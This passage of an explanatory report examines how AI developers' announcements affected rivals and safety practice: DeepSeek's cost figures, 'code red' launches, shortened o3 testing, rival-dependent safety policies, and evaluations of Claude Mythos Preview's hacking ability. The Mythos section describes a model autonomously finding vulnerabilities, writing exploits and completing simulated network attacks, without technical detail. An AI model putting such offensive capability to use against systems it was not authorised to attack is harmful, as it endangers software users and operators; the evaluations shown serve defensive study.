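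Some people suspected DeepSeek of lying, which Epoch AI found implausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) supports Epoch AI's view. It estimates from V3's published size and training data that training should have taken about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The paper prices those hours at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, so the dollar amount depends heavily on the assumed rental price.

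Owning the equipment costs far more than the training run DeepSeek reported. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that shares its computers, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, with another $944 million in operating costs. The firm believed that they had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The H100s have the same computing power as the H800s but exchange data faster. That many chips could provide the run's 2.788 million hours in less than six days. The two figures are compatible because DeepSeek reported the cost of one successful run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of being able to do such runs.

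### How investors read it

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model was about as good at mathematics and science as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download its weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. DeepSeek had not published a training cost for R1, so people mistakenly used V3's. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gives R1 a reported training cost of under $6 million.

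The $5.6 million figure for V3 covers one training run, so it is fairer to compare it with the cost of other training runs than with the billions that US companies were spending on data centers for their entire business. V3 was still impressively cheap by that measure. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates of the cost of the computing used to train GPT-4 ($79 million), Meta's Llama 3.1 ($170 million) and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra ($192 million), which are about 14 to 34 times the figure for V3. Some of the difference arose because V3 came later, when developers knew how to train models more efficiently.

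Share prices hardly moved for several days after the release. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, a month after the cost figure became public. The company lost about $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

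Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues that investors took the claim as news about how many chips AI would need. The losses fit this explanation, since an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5% and Meta, which buys chips, rose 1.9%. Investors also had better evidence than the training cost, because DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and other companies could run the model themselves to check whether that price was realistic. Taboga warns that the fall came during earnings season and does not try to isolate the effect of R1.

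The investors who sold Nvidia expecting demand for chips to fall were wrong. Its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, because cheaper models led people to use AI far more. When another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%. Rival Chinese developers had the worst losses, with Zhipu AI falling 35.1%. K3 was nearly as good as the best American models but not unusually cheap. Running it through a standard set of tests cost only 29% less than running GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model. The contrast supports Taboga's view that investors in January 2025 reacted more to the cost claim than to the arrival of a Chinese competitor, though the K3 release also coincided with other bad news for chip stocks.

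### How American companies and officials responded

OpenAI cut its prices twice within days, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). On January 29, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models, meaning trained on their output. If so, DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure also left out work that OpenAI had paid for. Two days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. The *Brief analysis* describes this release as a response to DeepSeek, but OpenAI had already announced o3-mini in December, so R1 could at most have affected the release date.

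American companies also released more models with downloadable weights. Taboga counts OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron among the responses. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, because Altman said on January 31 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. Google had released the first Gemma models almost a year before R1.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. US officials suspected that DeepSeek had obtained H100s, which it could not legally buy. Which chips DeepSeek used mattered for policy because a cheap model trained on permitted chips would suggest that export controls had failed to hold China back, while one trained on smuggled chips would suggest that the government needed to enforce the controls better.

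### What DeepSeek disclosed later

DeepSeek gave its first cost figure for R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that turning the base model into R1 had cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. DeepSeek also denied training R1 on its rivals' output.

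DeepSeek had used 512 H800s for this stage. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported that Nvidia confirmed delivering the H800s before US restrictions on them took effect. DeepSeek also acknowledged using Nvidia A100 chips to prepare a smaller prototype. According to the article, outside estimates of V3's full cost ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

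Some readers then repeated the January mistake with a smaller number. CTV News reported that R1 had cost $294,000 to train and mentioned Altman's 2023 remark that training a foundation model had cost "much more" than $100 million. But the $294,000 covered only the last stage of training and left out the cost of training the foundation model, which Altman was talking about.

### Who was responsible for the wrong impression

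OpenAI chose the conditions that flattered o3. It decided which version to test and how much computing power it could use, and it controlled when the public learned that it owned the mathematics test. DeepSeek, by contrast, stated the main limits of its training cost figure right after giving it, but its audience repeated the figure without them.

The contrast between the two cases is imperfect. Chen mentioned the heavy computing, and OpenAI published the lower score, so people left out stated limits in OpenAI's case too. DeepSeek wrote that its total training costs "amount to only $5.576M", and its summary of the report gives the chip hours for "full training" without mentioning the exclusions. The company then said very little in public while others misread the figure in its favor. OpenAI still bears more of the blame, because a careful reader of DeepSeek's report could have avoided the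 mistake in January 2025, while even Epoch's own mathematicians could not work out what OpenAI's 25% meant.

Outsiders could also check DeepSeek's claims more easily than OpenAI's score. They could test R1's abilities immediately and estimate V3's chip hours from its design, though they could not see DeepSeek's research budget. Nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the 25% score, because the company never sold that version of o3 with that much computing power. Having learned from its part in the launch, ARC Prize now requires anyone reporting a score to report its cost too.

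### Beliefs about the race, and safety effort

The o3 scores made OpenAI's lead look larger than its products did. Rivals also learned from them that a model could improve greatly by using more computing power on each answer, which was probably more useful to them than the exact score. R1 made the lead look smaller, and Altman said on January 31 that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in earlier years. But R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier, not o3. A comparison of costs frightened investors, and many people mistook it for evidence that China had caught up.

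In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its safety effort. This effect is hard to find in the events of early 2025. In the months before o3's release, OpenAI let outside safety researchers examine the model, and *Early access for safety testing* invited applications until January 10. This testing was additional, but OpenAI planned it before R1 appeared. Reports that OpenAI later shortened its own safety testing of o3 point to competition in general, not to DeepSeek's figure. The method used to train o3-mini to reason through OpenAI's safety rules also dates from December, before R1.

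Government policy had changed too early to be a response. Meyer reported that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on January 20, ending the requirement that developers share safety-test results with the government before releasing new models. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and the market fell a week later.

The change most clearly linked to R1 was an increase in safety effort. OpenAI had decided to release a model with open weights, which it could not take back once released, and in July 2025 it postponed the release for more safety tests. Cuts to safety testing would be much harder to see from outside. Price reductions are public, but if Google or Anthropic had shortened a testing schedule by a week in February 2025 because of DeepSeek, only their employees would know.

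## Launches that moved rivals' release dates

Release dates are much easier to observe than testing schedules. Twice in three years, a developer that believed a rival was overtaking it declared a "code red" and soon launched a competing product.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's launch | ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Gemini 3, November 18, 2025 |
| "Code red" | Known by December 22, 2022 | December 1, 2025 |
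| Response announced | Bard, February 6, 2023 | GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 |
| Response open to the public | March 21, 2023 | December 11, 2025 |
| Days from rival's launch to public release | 111 | 23 |

### Google after ChatGPT

Google's managers treated ChatGPT as a threat to the company's search business. The New York Times reported that they had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of many groups. According to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, teams were to work on new AI products until a Google conference, probably in May. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that Pichai held strategy meetings in December and that the company asked its founders, Page and Brin, for help. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase "code red" himself, but he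 didn't deny that someone had (Fortune, 2023).

ChatGPT seems to have affected Google's willingness to release AI products much more than its ability to build them. Google had shown a conversational language model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public. In December 2022 its executives were still cautious in public about adding AI features, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Within a few months they wanted generative AI in every major Google service with more than a billion users and planned to launch more than 20 AI products in 2023, The Decoder reported.

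When Google announced Bard on February 6, only selected testers could use it. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. An answer in Google's advertisement for Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004. After reporters noticed the mistake, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

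An unchecked advertisement and a product that customers could not yet use both suggest haste. That April, the press also reported that employees who had tried Bard had urged Google not to launch it. The evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's plans is therefore strong, but the size of the change is harder to measure because Google has never published the date, if it had one, on which it would otherwise have released a chatbot.

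### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Three years later, the companies had changed places (Goldman, 2025). In a December 1 memo, Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted the service to respond faster, fail less often and adapt better to individual users. Fortune (2025) reported that he also warned of "rough vibes" and economic headwinds, and that OpenAI had been counting on some of the postponed projects to help it break even by 2030.

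The memo is better evidence than most public statements about competition, because Altman was writing to his own staff and telling them to delay revenue. But he must have known that a memo to the whole company would leak, and it reached the press within a day.

It is much less clear that the memo led to GPT-5.2. The day after Altman sent it, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) described a new flagship reasoning model as already in development. On December 9, Fortune reported, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, promised a series of releases "starting fairly soon". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that on launch day Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the model was not a direct result of the code red.

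Simo was almost certainly right about the model itself, since no company can train and test a frontier model in ten days. But OpenAI could still have moved the release date. The TechTrenches blog post *When Announcements Replace Innovation* claims that GPT-5.2 came out two to three weeks early, but gives no source. The gaps between OpenAI's releases offer some support, since GPT-5.1 came out 97 days after GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came out only 29 days after GPT-5.1. Competition most likely brought the launch forward by days or weeks and changed the model very little.

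GPT-5.2 roughly closed the gap that had alarmed Altman. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 tied Gemini 3 on a combined coding index and scored 99% on a mathematics competition, compared with 96% for Gemini 3. Around the time of the launch, Altman said Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. GPT-5.2 was too new to have limited the harm, so he had probably overestimated the threat when he wrote the memo.

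The projects OpenAI is known to have delayed were commercial. Moving staff off advertising to respond to a rival doesn't necessarily weaken a company's safety work. But a faster launch can leave less time for testing, and the press accounts of the memo don't show whether that happened with GPT-5.2.

### How often launches coincide by chance

Commentators often infer a response from dates alone, especially when two companies announce something on the same day. Suppose that each of two companies makes announcements on 30 of the year's 250 working days and that both choose their days at random. Each of the first company's days has a 30 in 250 chance of also being one of the second company's, so they will share

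30 × 30/250 = 3.6 days a year

on average. The chance that they share at least one is about 98%. Eight or more shared days would be surprising, because that would happen by chance in only about 1.5% of years.

Real companies don't choose days at random. If both avoid Mondays and Fridays, they have only 150 days to choose from, and the expected number of shared days rises to 6. Three companies form three pairs, which raises the original figure of 3.6 to 10.8. An observer who remembers only the coincidences will think rivals are responding to each other all year.

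The result also depends heavily on what counts as an announcement. The companies' news pages mix new models with partnerships, acquisitions and policy papers. Companies routinely announce something on the same day if all of these count, but rarely if only important models do. In an April 2025 post, OpenAI listed six releases for which it had published safety findings, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Anthropic introduced new models on three days in the same period, which had about 200 working days. By chance, the two companies' releases would coincide on an average of 6 × 3/200, or 0.09, days, and they did not coincide on any.

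On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex Launch Within Minutes* puts the gap between the releases at 20 to 27 minutes. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called the two "dueling models". If each company makes eight major releases a year, two of them should fall on the same day by chance about once every four years. Two launches at random times in an eight-hour day would be within 27 minutes of each other about 11% of the time, so releases this close together should happen by chance about once in 36 years.

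That number depends heavily on assumptions about launch times, so it doesn't prove that one company was responding to the other. American developers tend to launch in the morning, Pacific time. If both companies always launched within the same two hours, the coincidence should happen about once in ten years, and among three such companies about once in three years. People also calculate the probability of a coincidence after noticing it, when many others would have seemed just as striking.

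The Super Bowl, three days later, may also have given both companies a reason to choose that week. OpenAI used its advertisement there to promote Codex, its coding app, instead of ChatGPT (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). A company that has paid for such an advertisement has good reason to release a new version of the product just before it airs.

FoxxeLabs also reports that Anthropic made its announcement 15 minutes earlier than planned, at 9:45 a.m. Pacific time. FoxxeLabs is not a strong source, but if it is right, Anthropic knew or guessed what OpenAI was about to do. That would explain why Anthropic went first, but not why both companies had chosen that Thursday. A 15-minute change makes no difference to safety testing.

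### What would show that a company moved its date

The best evidence of whether a launch moved a rival's release date would be a release plan written before that launch. If an OpenAI document from early November 2025 scheduled GPT-5.2 for January, the argument that OpenAI moved the date in response would be nearly conclusive. That argument would fail if the document already listed December 11, the actual release date, however alarmed Altman was on December 1. Courts can obtain such documents, as the Telex and Microsoft disputes showed, but reporters usually have to rely on employees who remember the plan.

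When a company's original release plan isn't available, the state of the product at launch can help show whether the company rushed. A company that rushes is likely to announce something customers cannot yet use, leave out features or publish its safety findings late. Bard fits this description better than GPT-5.2, which was on sale the day OpenAI announced it. But if a company had booked a hall or bought advertising months before its rival's launch, the date was probably already fixed.

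GPT-5.2 came out 16 working days after Gemini 3, but that timing could easily have been chance. A company that makes eight major releases a year on random days has about a 40% chance of making at least one in any 16 working days. The memo, unlike the dates, shows that OpenAI's leaders were reacting to Google.

### Testing in days instead of months

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times published the most direct evidence so far that competition had reduced a frontier developer's safety testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, but testers had only days to examine o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times's sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025).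 They said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that they also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Four days later, it expanded on this argument in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of its revised policy on severe risks. It wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up.

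Under the new policy, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, with warning scores set in advance. If a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that no further action is necessary. If the group wants more evidence, slower work follows, such as laboratory studies and testing by outside experts. This could explain how testing went from months to days without anyone skipping a required step. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also states that each round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If people keep finding new abilities for months, faster computers cannot fully replace that time.

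The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 exaggerates the change somewhat. GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, and OpenAI had to develop many of its tests as it went along. By 2025, OpenAI had tests from several earlier reasoning models and had offered outside researchers early access to the December version of o3. But it released a different version, so the earlier work could not fully substitute for new tests.

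The accounts of eight people with direct knowledge are good evidence that testers had less time and believed competition was the reason. These accounts don't link the cut in testing time to any particular announcement by a rival. They are more consistent with steady pressure for frequent releases than with a sudden response to one launch. In the race experiment described earlier, by contrast, players reacted to an opponent's latest move.

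### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Under its revised framework, OpenAI could also weaken its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. A model has High capability if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and Critical capability if it could create an unprecedented way of causing such harm.

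OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admits the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning behind the clause concerns marginal risk, the harm that OpenAI's own model would add. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a cyberattack, and 90 can already get it from a rival's unprotected model. OpenAI's strictest safeguards can then stop at most 10, while still blocking some legitimate users. Critics thought the clause encouraged OpenAI to follow the least careful company. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported criticism from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

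The conditions partly answer this objection. Because OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, the clause cannot lead two companies to repeatedly undercut each other. But it does let the least careful company determine roughly how far everyone else may lower their safeguards. Under a less noticed passage that may matter more, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of rivals, whenever it decides if a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not clearly apply to that judgment, so a rival's release could affect a decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

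OpenAI's policy may soon change again. The company was revising it in August 2026 after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

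Anthropic had made a stronger promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Later versions let it relax its requirements if a rival went ahead without similar protections, so the promise was not quite as firm as many people thought. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026.

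Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act; American politics had turned against regulation; and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, it said the highest security standard proposed by the research organization RAND was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

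Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company was responding to what it expected from its rivals rather than to a particular launch.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still preferred that Anthropic drop the commitments openly rather than quietly break them later. Both points seem right. A promise to pause is useful to rivals mainly because it lets them predict what the company will do when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it faced that situation.

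Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI did so after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. The policy was not the only influence, since the British government was also pressing developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a developer's announcement plausibly led its rivals to promise more caution.

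Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it matches their precautions. In the first case, Anthropic resembles the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who can act safely because its lead is wide. In the second, it resembles the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's papers, which slow down when they can see others doing so.

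Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or nobody can tell how careful it is. That case is the most dangerous in the models and probably the most common in practice. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, which leaves the decision to its judgment. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the company did pause the general release of new advanced models that November.

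Rivals' announcements can also directly affect safety through Anthropic's first commitment, which lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A competitor that announced a powerful unreleased model could therefore end Anthropic's obligation to wait, even if the claim were exaggerated, because Anthropic would have trouble finding clear evidence that the model did not exist. OpenAI's clause is harder to trigger with a false claim, because OpenAI must confirm what its rival has built before lowering its own safeguards.

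## Claude Mythos Preview: testing the claim that a model was too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version, saying it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had trained and released their own copy. Critics accused OpenAI of using a safety warning as advertising, and outsiders struggled to settle the argument because nobody had a good test of how much harm a text generator could do. In 2026 Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, one of GPT-2's creators, made a similar claim about a model, but the danger was hacking, which is much easier to test.

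### The leak, the announcement and Project Glasswing

News of the model got out on March 26, 2026, after Anthropic left a draft announcement where outsiders could find it. The company officially announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it would give access to members of a new program, also called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had models this capable.

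Anthropic's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

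Anthropic said it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. This position was more limited than "too dangerous to release", the phrase people soon used to sum up the announcement.

### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits.

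Anthropic said that Mythos had discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had reportedly found nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic's examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem.

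The main evidence on exploits came from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day. It described an experiment with flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The post also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Anthropic concluded that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at this work.

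Some of these examples are less alarming than they sound. The 181 exploits worked against Firefox's JavaScript engine running on its own, not against the complete browser. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it. Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was much more serious because it could give an outsider complete control of a server. Mythos both found that flaw and wrote the exploit for it.

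Outsiders could check very few of the "thousands" of vulnerabilities, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this level of agreement held for the rest, Mythos had found more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe candidates first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

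Carlini and colleagues also published cryptographic hashes of some unreleased reports. Nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, but anyone who later sees the document can use the hash to confirm that it has not changed. Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw, which would let outsiders check part of the claim. The hashes prevented Anthropic from inventing those findings later, but Anthropic chose which reports to include.

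### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined an early version of Mythos. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

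On April 30 AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos on expert-level hacking puzzles, though the difference was small enough to be chance, and that it completed the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

AISI had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to Glasswing members, but many people took the result to mean that Anthropic's lead had vanished within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported better results for a newer version of Mythos, including the first completion of "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

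| AISI test | Mythos, early version | Mythos, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level puzzles | 73% in the first report, 68.6% in the April 30 comparison | No separate figure | 71.4% |
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 later |
| "Cooling Tower", complete attacks | None | 3 of 10 | None |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a small difference. If two equally good models completed nine of 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would happen by chance more than a third of the time. The "Cooling Tower" results make a real difference more likely, but AISI's tests don't show a large lead over GPT-5.5.

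AISI tested the models on networks with no active defenders and did not penalize them for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests also had little bearing on Anthropic's most striking claim, because none required a model to find an unknown flaw in software that experts had studied for decades.

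### Whether other models could find the same flaws

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested that claim within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicized and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw.

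Fort argued that the valuable part of AI security work was the system around the model, which is what AISLE sells. He acknowledged not having shown that small models could find the flaws in a complete program. The small models also described how an attack on FreeBSD might work, but nobody tried to get one working.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code. Fort then ran six models three times each on the corrected version. They raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. If a program had 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model that always caught the flaw but wrongly flagged two-thirds of the others would produce 667 warnings, only one of them real. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than code that closely resembles a known flaw, but a test that shows a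 model only the flawed function can't measure false alarms.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with most of the help removed. According to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), each model received the whole file that contained each flaw and had eight attempts. No model fully identified either flaw, though GPT-5.4 twice named the right function and part of the FreeBSD problem. When Semgrep showed the models only the faulty function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 largely explained the FreeBSD flaw every time, but complete explanations of the OpenBSD flaw were still rare.

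Semgrep did not test Mythos, so its results don't show how often Mythos would have succeeded in eight attempts. Anthropic had run Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000 in total. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of its attempts will miss it in all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

A third security vendor got a much better result from Opus 4.6. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided a file into pieces, and separate copies then examined the pieces. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, whereas it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's attempts, which used the whole file. Of Vidoc's five cases, Opus 4.6 reproduced three and GPT-5.4 two. Scanning a file cost less than $30. However, Vidoc chose files it knew contained a flaw, and it did not try to build exploits. *Finding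 zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC in August, also reported replicating Mythos's results with commercial models and a specialized workflow.

So the search procedure mattered about as much as the model. Anthropic had used a careful procedure too: Mythos ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, separate copies searched different files, and another copy filtered the reports. Some of Mythos's apparent superiority could have come from spending heavily on this search.

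All these replications are biased in Mythos's favor because they started from a list of its successes. Opus 4.6 could at best equal Mythos on such a list, even if it would have found flaws that Mythos missed. A fairer test would give several models the same program, the same budget and no hints, then count the real flaws each one found.

### What happened in curl and Firefox

The closest thing to such a test involved curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Its developers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities, and curl's security team confirmed one, of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that he saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

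Curl's next release makes it unlikely that Mythos found so few flaws because there were almost none left to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, six of them found by AISLE. One of the six had been in the code since 2001, so it was there when Mythos searched. AISLE's system therefore did better than Mythos on curl, at least in that search. Nobody has published what either search cost, and all 18 flaws were of low or medium severity.

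Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and 271 of those came from Mythos. This is good evidence that Mythos can find real flaws in large numbers, because Mozilla had to accept and repair each one. It is weaker evidence that Mythos improves on earlier models, because Mozilla had already received 112 reports from Opus 4.6, all of them real bugs, and nobody has published how much more computing the Mythos search used.

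A similar uncertainty affects the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 notable organizations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Epoch AI pointed out that spending on searching for vulnerabilities had risen sharply at the same time. Anthropic's OpenBSD runs cost about $20 each on average, so $100 million in credits would pay for five million runs at that rate.

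XBOW, a startup that sells automated security testing, compared models on cost. Anthropic had invited it to try Mythos about a month before the announcement. XBOW tested the models on web applications with known vulnerabilities and counted a success only if its system could prove that the flaw was exploitable. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the applications' source code.

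Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. Mythos cost five times as much as an Opus model, and Ziegler found that XBOW could get better results for less money by letting a cheaper model work longer. XBOW had reasons both to overstate and to understate Mythos's abilities, since Anthropic gave it early access and its business depends on customers believing that a model alone is not enough.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that other companies also found these models worked best with experienced researchers who could check the findings and separate usable vulnerabilities from noise. Epoch AI nevertheless thought Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws might mostly be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That could save defenders a lot of work even if older models can spot the same flaws.

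### Building exploits

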